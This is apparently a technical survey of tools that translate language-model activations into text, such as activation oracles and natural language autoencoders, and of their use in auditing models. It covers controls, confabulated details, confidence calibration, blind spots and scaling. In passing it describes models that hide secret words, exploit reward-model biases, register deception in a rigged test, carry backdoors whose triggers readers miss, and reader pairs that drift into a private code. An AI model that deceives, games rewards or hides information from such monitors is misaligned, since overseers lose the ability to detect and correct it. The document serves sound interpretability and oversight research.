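The first is a text-only baseline. A model gets the subject model's input and the question, but no activations. If it does as well as the reader, the test can't show that the reader found anything beyond the text. The baseline has to be as good at answering as the reader, or the comparison is misleading. On the original PersonaQA, the Ministral reader named the right country every time and the text-only model only 3% of the time, but this gap wasn't evidence of privileged information. The reader had been guessing from names, and its accuracy fell to 1% when the facts were shuffled. The text-only model had scored badly because it often refused to answer or used up its 20 tokens on chat.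 Training the baseline on the same questions, with text in place of activations, would remove most of this handicap.

The second control uses a reader whose knowledge differs from the subject model's. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs that the two models would answer differently, then checking whether the subject model's activations change the reader's answer. Fine-tuning can create such cases, as in PersonaQA. They could also arise when one model's training data ends later than the other's.

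Using an unrelated model as the reader is harder. When the team trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, while Llama's own reader scored between 0.41 and 0.84. Ministral described paella as coming from Japan, for example. Its scores are too low to tell whether the activations lacked the knowledge or Ministral had failed to learn Llama's format, and the team acknowledges that its training may have been inadequate. Fine-tuning only the subject model avoids most of this problem, because the subject's activations stay similar to the reader's.

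The third control is to swap or blank the activations while the question stays the same. For a swap, the best replacement comes from another model that processed the same text, so that neither the text nor the reader can account for a change in the answer. The useful quantity is the difference in accuracy,

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(h_{\text{own}}) - \text{Acc}(h_{\text{swapped}})$$

where both terms count how often the answer is true of the original subject model. For instance, an oracle that scores 14% with the right activations and 13% with swapped ones has learned almost nothing from the subject model, even if an untrained reader scores only 5%.

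Blank activations show what the reader would answer from the question alone. They would expose a reader that agrees with any currency the question names, or one that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem. A vector of zeros won't work for an activation oracle, because its injection formula divides by the vector's length. Researchers can reasonably substitute the average activation, or leave the placeholder as it is. But neither is quite like normal input, so a reader may produce nonsense with a blank and still rely on its own knowledge with a real activation. Swapped activations avoid this problem because they are ordinary inputs.

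A reader may fail one of these tests because the activations don't contain the fact. A linear probe can check for this if there are enough examples to train one. If the probe recovers the fact, the activations contain it and the reader failed to report it. When the probe fails too, the fact may be absent from those activations, or present in a form that a linear probe can't pick up.

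## How far a single statement can be trusted: false details, confidence and blind spots

Tests with text-only baselines and swapped activations measure a reader's performance over hundreds of cases, but an auditor must often decide whether to act on a single sentence, such as "the user's first language is Russian". Readers with good average scores still make many false statements, so it helps to know which kinds of statement tend to be true and what other evidence could confirm them.

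### Themes, details and repetition

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write descriptions containing many claims about the input text, which anyone who has the text can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, including one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the descriptions into separate claims, rated how specific they were, and checked each claim against the text.

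Claims about themes, for example that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. One description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's annals, although the text didn't include that source.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. The text explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description, produced by an NLA for a Qwen model, correctly states that the last clause gives someone's real name, but wrongly gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

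The details may often be missing from the activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed each of 1,517 specific claims written by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound on the share of details present in the activation, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be there only 28% of the time. But linear probes also recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general topic. The verbalizer therefore often writes details that the activation doesn't supply, and its training rarely penalises a wrong guess.

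Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across descriptions of nearby tokens. They generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at earlier positions. The result may be partly because themes are both more accurate and more likely to recur than names. The ten descriptions are also not independent, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same model describes them all. The check is slow because each description is about 500 tokens long.

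The team also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results were noisy for any single text, so the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

The reconstructor may also depend on false phrases that it and the verbalizer use as a private code. Dingeto found such phrases in all five standard training runs on small models, using template-based texts for which the true content of every activation could be computed. An independently trained reconstructor depended on those phrases far less often (8% to 23% of the time, compared with 53% to 89% for the one trained with the verbalizer), but it still depended on the true claims. A deletion test would therefore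 be more informative with a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer.

### Does longer training reduce false claims?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. They had expected it to fall, because training should gradually favour true claims if those help reconstruction more than false ones. They take the result as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage making things up.

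That reassuring result may not hold for other models. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The MATS experiments on Qwen2.5-7B had suggested the same trend. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims.

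Some of the 76% to 93% of claims judged unsupported may have been true. The language model that judged them saw only the text up to the activation, and it counted a claim as unsupported if that text neither stated nor implied it. NLAs learn during their warm start to describe what is likely to come next, so the judge could count even a correct prediction as unsupported. The descriptions were also informative enough that a judge shown only a description picked the real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

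Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor's having to return a single vector. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, and every activation has length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. These directions average to zero, so the lowest possible average error is 2. A description that narrows the direction to right or left is informative, but those two also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information.

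Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the second model a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards the verbalizer when the description helps remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the description "right or left" is enough to show that the original is "right". On the same three models, this method kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. However, the reward still doesn't compare the description with the text, and they acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording too.

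### Claims about the text and claims about the model

All of these error rates are for claims about the input. We can search the input for a king that a description mentions, but not for the model's suspicion that it is being tested, because that suspicion, if it exists, is in the activations that the reader was supposed to translate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results on false claims don't cover statements about the model's thinking.

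The error rate for claims about the text could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the model. A high rate of invented details is still a good reason for caution, because the same verbalizer writes both kinds of claim under a reward that checks neither. But a detail that is false of the text may be true of the model. For example, a model reading about Korean historical records might well represent the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* without having seen the title. Conversely, a verbalizer that describes the text accurately may have recovered the text and inferred its claims about the model from it. Šekrst and Geld compare this with findings in human psychology that people's reports of their own reasons can differ from the process that governed their behaviour.

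The rule about repetition is also harder to apply to the model's thinking. A theme runs through a whole text, but a model might register a mistake at only one token. In the rigged arithmetic test, the references to deception appeared only where Opus 4.6 gave its answer. A reader who discounts every claim that doesn't recur would miss such a brief thought, but many of the claims that don't recur are invented.

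Some tests check claims closer to the ones that matter in an audit. Bazzani and Mossing test whether an NLA can identify that a hint misled the subject model, or catch a fabrication that the model doesn't admit to. Because the experimenter has an answer to compare with the description, they can measure an error rate for a few kinds of claim about the model, but an auditor's claim may be of a different kind.

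### Confidence in an oracle's answer

An activation oracle gives a short answer to a question, usually with no sign of how certain it is. A confidence score would help if it were well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One groups the answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

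$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose an oracle gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, and 30 are right. It gives another 50 with 30% confidence, and 15 are right. Its accuracy in the first group is 60%, which is 30 points below its confidence, and its accuracy in the second group matches its confidence, so the error is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$.

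Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without helping readers decide which answers to believe. An oracle that is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score. A second measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

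*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of getting a score from four oracles built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The test was the Taboo game, with 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the subject model and three wordings of the question, or 6,000 cases per oracle. No method could be right more than one time in 20 without the activations. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four oracles.

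| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

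An oracle's numerical rating of its own confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. For a model hiding the word "blue", the Qwen oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Measuring confidence by agreement among samples gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that the written number reflects chat models' tendency to express high confidence whatever the evidence. The probabilities the oracle assigned to five labels, from "very low" to "very high", were more informative, even though "very high" was nearly always the most probable.

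In forced choice, the researchers calculate the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 words and take the highest. This more than doubled accuracy on two of the oracles. Most wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice found the right word, so the oracle often has more information than its written answer shows. The most confident half of its forced choices were right at least 90% of the time.

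But forced choice needs a list of candidates, 20 in this study, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive doesn't have one. It also picks a word even when the model has no secret, and all the models in this study had one. For open questions, Torrielli and colleagues recommend judging confidence by how much sampled answers agree. The sampling temperature, which sets how much the answers vary, affects the calibration, and five known secret words were enough to tune it. They also chose the best layer for three of the oracles by measuring accuracy, which an auditor can't do without known answers. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% at the layer halfway up the model and 41% at the layer three quarters of the way up.

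### Consensus sampling

One can also use agreement to filter answers. In consensus sampling, one asks the same question $k$ times, with some randomness, and accepts an answer only if at least a set share of the samples agree on it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested this on the Taboo game with ten samples and a threshold of 80%. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. With the threshold, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions got an accepted answer.

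Out of 1,000 questions, this leaves 194 answers, about 183 of them right and 11 wrong. Accepting every first answer would give 466 right and 534 wrong. Consensus removes nearly all the errors, but it also loses about 283 correct answers and takes ten times as much computation. Correct answers are lost because the threshold can reject a word the oracle gets right more often than not. If the oracle gives the right word 60% of the time and the samples are independent, that word reaches eight out of ten only about 17% of the time. If the oracle gives it 90% of the time, it passes 93% of the time.

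This tradeoff works well for an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but less well for one who must show that nothing is hidden in a model, because four in five questions go unanswered. Samples are also harder to compare when the answers are whole sentences rather than single words.

Agreement between samples measures how consistently the oracle answers, not whether it has read the activation. In the PersonaQA experiments, readers kept connecting Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan after the subject model had learned that he was French. A reader with such a strong association would probably repeat it in most samples and pass the agreement threshold. Checking for agreement works well against random errors, which may be more common in the Taboo game than in questions that invite a stereotype.

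### AVPO: recovering the text before answering

Oracles read the activation and answer the question in one step, so it is hard to see where an error arose. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* separates these steps with a method called AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization). One model, the inverter, reconstructs the source text from a single activation without access to any question. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, then answers the question from the reconstruction alone. A user can check whether the reconstruction supports the answer.

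The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens from the activation at their last token. This treats every token as equally important, so a second phase has the inverter write eight versions of each text and scores them with

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ measures whether the version supports a correct answer about the text's overall meaning, and $D$ does the same for a detail. $A$ compares the proper nouns and numbers in the two texts, rewarding matches and penalising extras. Training then makes a high-scoring version more likely relative to a low-scoring one. Training only on the better versions, without this contrast, hardly helped.

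On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the best earlier reader scored 45.4% on questions about the overall meaning and 53.1% on questions about details. AVPO's best scores were 62.5% and 62.4%, which gives the paper's reported gains of 17.1 and 9.3 points. The score on overall meaning came from an inverter built on a smaller Qwen model, and the score on details came from one built on a copy of Llama.

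Qwen3-32B both supplied the training scores and graded the test, so AVPO may have partly learned to produce text that this model scores highly. That can't explain all of the improvement, because AVPO also did better at identifying the intent of harmful requests when GPT-4.1-mini was the grader (77% against 66% for the best earlier reader). AVPO also made outputs more repetitive. After four rounds of the second phase, the share of the Qwen inverter's outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%.

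On one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text it hadn't trained on, AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three earlier readers. It gave the correct name in only 3% of cases, so it mostly left the name out. The rate of invented names was already 6% before the second phase, which suggests that the improvement comes from reconstructing the text first. The second phase also reduced accuracy about the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as answering with no information.

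The researchers point out that a failed reconstruction may be the inverter's fault, so a missing name doesn't prove that the activation lacked it. A larger limit for auditing is that AVPO's training and tests all use the source text as the right answer. Suppose the subject model associates Alice with Ireland but the text doesn't mention Ireland. An inverter that wrote "Ireland" would lose points for an extra proper noun, even if the activation did contain the association. Better recovery of the input therefore isn't evidence that an inverter picks up what the subject model adds to it, and this training may discourage the inverter from reporting those additions.

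### When a reader leaves something out

A reader can also mislead by leaving things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that a fine-tuned oracle can develop a blind spot for one concept. An ordinary oracle could often name the concept from the same kind of activations, and a linear probe could still detect it inside the failing oracle, so the information had reached that oracle but was missing from its answer. The failing oracle remained better at naming other concepts, and it was often confident in the wrong word.

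The experiments used one eight-billion-parameter model and five secret words, so it isn't clear how common such blind spots are. They would be hard to notice, because an oracle with a good overall score could still have one, and consensus sampling wouldn't help if the oracle confidently repeated the same wrong word. The best safeguards are a second activation reader with different training and a test on activations known to contain the concept. The test requires knowing which concept to look for, so it can support a claim that a model doesn't represent a specific concept, but it can't rule out hidden information in general.

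### Checking a statement by other means

When a decision depends on a reader's statement, the best evidence comes from a method that doesn't rely on the reader. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are a convenient first check because a different tool extracts them from the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong overall agreement between their NLAs' descriptions and the active features, but they note that this is hard to measure precisely because the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features. For instance, a feature for Russian culture would fit the claim that the model believes the user is Russian, but it could also be active just because the model is processing the word "vodka".

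A linear probe can test a narrower claim if the subject model is trained for it in advance. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during the subject model's training so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In a test on Pythia-160M, a very small model, an adversary edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. A separately trained probe still distinguished the lies from true claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on a model without the extra training. But the method covers only facts chosen before training, and it requires changing the subject model.

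Steering tests whether a representation affects behaviour. The rhyme and odd-number experiments turned an edited description into a vector, so they depended on the NLA's reconstructor. A vector computed from pairs of prompts, like the one Anthropic used for awareness of being tested, is more independent of the NLA. Either way, researchers should compare the effect with that of random or unrelated vectors, because pushing a model hard in almost any direction can change its behaviour.

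Attribution graphs don't require steering the model. In the rigged arithmetic test, they supported the NLA's account of an early calculation. However, they can't easily confirm a claim if the SAE has no feature for it.

Searching the training data is the check furthest from the activations. It confirmed the suspicion about untranslated replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to investigate why Opus 4.6 sometimes kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, when its own working gave 24. They had suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. Usually only the developer can search this data. A large collection will also contain something that fits almost any vague hypothesis, so a match is convincing when the hypothesis was specific before the search began.

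Testing a statement by predicting behaviour requires only the ability to run the model. The tester works out what the statement implies about a changed prompt, writes that down, and runs the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues note that a tool's skill at such predictions isn't useful in itself, since anyone who can run the model can observe the result. The predictions are useful for testing the explanation, and the most informative prompts are those where the reader's statement and the transcript lead to different predictions. The swap of "vodka" for "champagne" was such a test, because someone with only the transcript might have attributed the Russian reply to "vodka".

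## Whether readers improve as the models they read grow

An auditor who checks a reader's statements one at a time will have more to check as models become more capable. It would help if readers improved too, without extra work. Researchers usually make a reader from a copy of the subject model, which suggests an argument that this should happen:

1. A copy shares the subject model's vector space, so it can learn to read the activations with little training.
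2. A copy of a more capable model knows more concepts and has words for them.
3. Researchers can generate training data without human labellers, so a larger reader can have as much as it needs.
4. Each more capable model therefore comes with a more capable reader.

The conclusion also requires that activations don't become harder to describe faster than readers get better at describing them. Let $A(r, s)$ be the accuracy of a reader with $r$ billion parameters on a subject model with $s$ billion, given a fixed amount of training. Replacing an 8B model and its copy with a 24B model and its copy changes the accuracy by

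$$A(24,24) - A(8,8) = \big[A(24,24) - A(8,24)\big] + \big[A(8,24) - A(8,8)\big]$$

The first bracket is the benefit of a larger reader. The second is the effect of a larger subject model, which is negative if larger models are harder to read. A study whose reader is always a copy of the subject model measures only the sum of the two. A positive sum could turn negative at larger sizes if the benefit of a larger reader levels off while the activations keep getting harder to describe. Readers of different sizes also need the same training budget. If the larger reader trained for longer, that may explain its lead, and developers would have to pay for the extra training with each new model.

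### Growing both models together

Pan and colleagues used subject models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each with a copy of itself as the reader. The readers' loss fell as both models grew. It also fell with more training data when they compared a quarter, a half and all of their dataset.

The result for data is easier to interpret than the result for size because the models stay the same. The loss measures how well a reader predicts the wording of answers that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote, and a larger language model predicts wording better even if it gets nothing from the activations. Running every reader again with swapped activations would show how much of the improvement depends on reading the activations.

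*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains language models to explain SAE features, reports a similar trend for Google's Gemma 3 models. With 12,000 training examples and features from an early layer, the 1B model scored 19.6 on one of the paper's three measures and the 4B model scored 32.9. Doubling the examples raised the 4B model's score on that measure to 37.6, while the 1B model's fell slightly to 17.6.

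Scores also tended to be higher for features from earlier layers. The researchers suggest this is because more of the reader's layers remain to process a feature after injection. Larger models usually have more layers, which may explain part of their advantage.

### A larger reader for the same subject model

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* includes a test that varies only the reader. All the activations come from layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B. The readers are two Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, a copy of the Llama model, and Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. Each reader reconstructs a short text from one activation, and a separate model uses the reconstruction to answer questions.

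Before preference training, which rewards better reconstructions, the first three readers averaged 34.8, 38.9 and 45.8 out of 100 across questions about overall meaning and about details. Mistral did best on both kinds of question. After one round of preference training, the order was the same, and the first three scored 40.9, 47.2 and 51.1.

The step from 38.9 to 45.8 combines two changes, because the 8B reader is both larger than the 4B reader and a copy of the subject model. Mistral's result is better evidence that size helps by itself. Mistral comes from a different company and doesn't share Llama's vector space, yet it read Llama's activations better than Llama's own copy did.

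However, the larger readers were harder to train. They memorised the training texts more readily, which made the results more sensitive to the training settings. Preference training also made Mistral noticeably worse at recovering the exact names and numbers in the text.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which mainly used Qwen readers with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, also found that larger readers generally did better. But in the work on explaining SAE features, a 70B Llama explained an 8B Llama's features no better than a copy of the 8B model did. Greater size therefore doesn't always make up for having to translate between vector spaces.

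A larger reader may also score higher because it guesses better. One test text in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* says that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards in March 2002. If the activation conveys only the event and the year, a small reader will probably invent a host, while a large one may remember the right name. The large reader would then score higher, even though both got the same information from the activation.

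### The same reader for a larger subject model

The main experiment in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* comes closest to varying the sizes of the subject model and the reader separately. It tests several methods on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Some methods use a copy of the subject model as the reader, and others use a small Qwen model. The table gives the average score on the two kinds of question. AVPO is the paper's own method, and "selected" means the training round that did best on separate validation data.

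| Reader | Method | 8B subject | 24B subject | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy | Activation oracle | 42.3 | 49.6 | +7.3 |
| Own copy | LatentQA | 47.5 | 51.6 | +4.1 |
| Own copy | AVPO, before preference training | 45.8 | 47.3 | +1.5 |
| Own copy | AVPO, selected | 60.8 | 58.7 | −2.1 |
| Qwen 4B | Universal verbalizer | 43.9 | 43.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 4B | AVPO, before preference training | 38.9 | 41.1 | +2.2 |
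| Qwen 4B | AVPO, selected | 62.4 | 63.8 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 0.6B | AVPO, before preference training | 34.8 | 32.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 0.6B | AVPO, one round | 40.9 | 41.0 | +0.1 |

When only the subject model grew, the reader's score changed by no more than 2.3 points, so the larger model's activations were about as easy to read as the smaller one's. When the reader grew too, the two question-answering methods improved by four to seven points, but AVPO's copies barely changed, and the fully trained one did slightly worse on the larger model.

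Differences of a point or two may be noise. When the researchers repeated the training of another reader with five random seeds, the benefit of one round of preference training varied by about one point. Besides differing in size, the two subject models come from different companies and have different training data. Their threefold difference in size is also small compared with the gap between them and the largest models in use.

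The main limitation is that the questions only concern a text of at most 64 tokens. A 24B model presumably represents much the same text as an 8B model, plus more of what the text implies. A reader could recover the text equally well from both and miss everything the larger model adds. These results suggest that recovering the input doesn't get harder as the subject model grows, but they don't test whether describing the model's own conclusions does.

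### How much a shared vector space matters

Before preference training, a copy of the model being read scored higher than an outside reader, but the outside reader overtook it afterwards. On the 24B model, preference training raised the 4B Qwen reader's score by 22.7 points. Replacing that reader with a copy of the 24B model, without preference training, would have added only 6.2 points. The grader's preferences may have inflated the 22.7-point gain, because the same Qwen model supplied the training scores and graded the test. Even so, the training method seems to have mattered more than the reader's size or whether it shared a vector space with the model it read.

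In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, readers made from other models also performed about as well as readers made from the subject model. The outside readers used a trained adapter to convert the activations into vectors they could process. A shared vector space therefore reduces the training a reader needs, but lacking one doesn't seem to limit how well an outside reader can learn to recover text.

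This weakens the argument for automatic scaling, because using a copy of the subject model as the reader is less important than that argument requires. Developers can also read a large model with a smaller, cheaper one or with one they trust more. But the outside reader must still have been trained on the relevant concepts. As the PersonaQA experiments showed, a reader trained without any mention of the invented sport Zephyrball can't be expected to name it.

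### Training data without human labels

Some training data, such as the context-prediction examples of Karvonen and colleagues, needs no labels and is practically unlimited. Their whole training set, including the labeled tasks, had about 65 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what language models train on. The reconstruction phase of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need labels either, because each activation is its own target.

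Other data needs a capable language model to write it. Pan and colleagues used o1-preview to write their answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write the summaries that start an NLA's training. They asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of each text, and acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents in this phase because such documents contain no assistant whose thoughts Claude might try to guess.

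The model being read was sometimes newer than the model that wrote the summaries used for training. For example, Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the Opus 4.6 NLA, and it can't describe a concept that only Opus 4.6 has. Developers could have the newest model write its own summaries, but the training data would then contain that model's mistakes about itself.

People may also lack words for some concepts that a more capable model uses, and then nobody can write correct answers to train the reader on. More data of the familiar kinds might not help, because the reader would still have to generalise to unfamiliar concepts, which is hard. Barez and colleagues list whether the learned translation generalises among the technical challenges for LatentQA.

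Experiments offer a way around this, because their results don't depend on anyone understanding the concept. Researchers can change part of an activation, record how the subject model's answer changes, and train a reader to predict that change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training general readers on such predictions alongside reconstruction and question answering. A reader that predicted the effects correctly would have captured something true about the unfamiliar concept, even if its description was clumsy. But experiments test only the effects that researchers think to measure, and a reader could predict them without being able to explain the concept to a person.

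### More training for the same model

For the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) after $n$ training steps roughly follows this formula:

$$\text{FVE}(n) \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Raising FVE by $\Delta$ therefore requires multiplying the number of steps by $10^{\Delta/b}$. For example, if ten times as many steps added 0.2 to FVE, going from 0.7 to 0.8 would take about 3.2 times as many steps, and reaching 0.9 would take ten times as many as reaching 0.7.

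This is evidence that developers can deliberately improve reconstruction, not that it improves automatically with a more capable model. It is also unclear whether the descriptions become more trustworthy, since the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in these NLAs. The descriptions' writing quality declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimisation will eventually turn the descriptions into a private code, although they haven't seen this in their runs.

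Some of the decline in writing quality may be avoidable. The original reward used the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm gave much better writing at the same FVE but slowed training.

Longer training doesn't steadily improve how well the descriptions report a particular concept either. In the audit of the Haiku model that exploits supposed reward-model biases, the descriptions mentioned those biases more often as training went on, but the mentions also spiked about halfway through, and the team couldn't explain why.

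### Three Claude models

The same paper compares NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Each NLA reads a layer two thirds of the way through its model, and all three were trained on the same data. The NLA for Opus had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, but it did best on four of the five tests of what the descriptions contain.

This could be good news for scaling if a more capable reader picks out more useful information even when it reconstructs less of the activation. A less encouraging explanation is that Opus's activations contain more than the description can hold, so the description leaves more out.

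The comparison can't show whether readers improve as the models they read grow, because the NLAs differed in number of training steps, computation per step and training settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the three results as independent demonstrations. FVE also depends on how spread out each model's activations are. The test scores are hard to compare too, because the Opus verbalizer may be better at inferring the text and the answers from partial information.

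A better experiment would train each NLA for the same number of steps and also use one fixed reader for all three models. It would include questions whose answers aren't in the text, such as what secret the researchers had trained into each model. If the Opus reader still did best on those questions and the fixed reader did no worse on Opus than on the smaller models, the case for scaling would be much stronger.

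### What training costs

The GPU time needed to train an activation oracle rises roughly in proportion to the model's size. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on an H100 for the 8B model and 90 hours on an H200, a version of the same chip with more memory, for the 70B model. The larger model has 8.75 times as many parameters and took nine times as long. At the same rate, and if a million examples were still enough, an oracle for a trillion-parameter model would take about 1,250 GPU-hours, which is very little compared with the GPU time needed to train the model itself.

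*Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports the GPU-hours needed for training on older A100 chips. Training an oracle took 24 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 97 for the 24B model, while LatentQA took 15 and 35. Tripling the model's size therefore multiplied the GPU-hours by about four for the oracle and by a little over two for LatentQA.

NLAs take much more compute to train than oracles. On Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 with reinforcement learning. That excludes the supervised warm start. Scaling Karvonen and colleagues' figures to 27 billion parameters gives about 34 GPU-hours for an oracle, so the reinforcement learning alone takes around 17 times as much compute.

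A smaller reader takes less compute to train. When *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used a 4B reader for a 12B subject model, the two training stages together took 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with 33.6 when the reader was a copy of the subject model. The smaller reader's loss was only 0.059 higher. The activations were saved in advance, so the subject model didn't have to stay in memory during training.

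Developers can also reuse a reader, since NLAs seem to transfer between versions of the same model. An entirely new model still needs a new reader or at least a new adapter.

### What reading costs

Running an NLA is often a bigger obstacle than training it. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position of a 10,000-token transcript takes

$$10{,}000 \times 500 = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ generated tokens}$$

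At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, this would take a little under 84 minutes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of transcripts much longer than this, and infeasible to read every token a model produces during large-scale reinforcement learning. Linear probes and SAEs might require little enough compute for that.

The reader generates 500 tokens for each token it reads, regardless of the model's size. If the reader is a copy of the subject model, the compute needed to run each model grows at the same rate, so reading takes the same amount of compute relative to running the subject model. The total compute for reading increases if models work on longer tasks, because there are more positions to read.

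An auditor can limit the amount of generated text by reading only a sample of positions. Reading 50 positions takes 25,000 generated tokens and reading 300 takes 150,000, whatever the length of the transcript. But a sample can easily miss something that appears at only one token. If a 10,000-token transcript has a single revealing position, 50 random positions include it 0.5% of the time and 300 include it 3%. Choosing positions with a probe that takes little compute makes finding it more likely, provided that the probe responds to the kind of thing the auditor is looking for.

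An activation oracle takes less compute to run than an NLA because it answers one question at a time. A ten-token answer for every position in the same transcript would take 100,000 tokens. If an auditor asked 50 questions at each position, the oracle would generate as much text as an NLA.

### What a description leaves out

A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, but the NLA's description stays under 500 tokens. As a rough illustration, suppose each token of ordinary English carries about three bits of information, so a 500-token description holds around 1,500 bits. If only one bit of each number in the activation mattered, a vector of 5,000 numbers would hold 5,000 bits and one of 10,000 would hold 10,000. The description would cover a smaller share of the larger vector, however well the reader understood it.

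An auditor doesn't need all those bits. Much of an activation may concern grammar or the exact position in the text, while the auditor mostly wants to know about goals, beliefs and plans. Longer descriptions, or several descriptions of the same activation, could include more of these. But relaxing the length limit would make it easier for the verbalizer to copy out the input. Asking an activation oracle specific questions avoids this problem, as long as the auditor knows what to ask.

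Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with an implanted backdoor, which may be unable to state its trigger even though other techniques can detect it. Goel and colleagues had found the same weakness in their adapter, which failed to name the trigger in any of 100 models. A more capable copy wouldn't necessarily do better, because the difficulty isn't a lack of vocabulary.

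Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that this hasn't been a barrier in their audits so far. Their experience is useful evidence about the cases they examined, but researchers who look for problems by reading descriptions will mostly find the ones that descriptions can express. Probes and SAEs don't depend on the reader's ability to put something into words, so they can find some of the problems that descriptions miss. An auditor can also test for a trigger by searching for inputs that change the model's behaviour, though the number of possible inputs is enormous.

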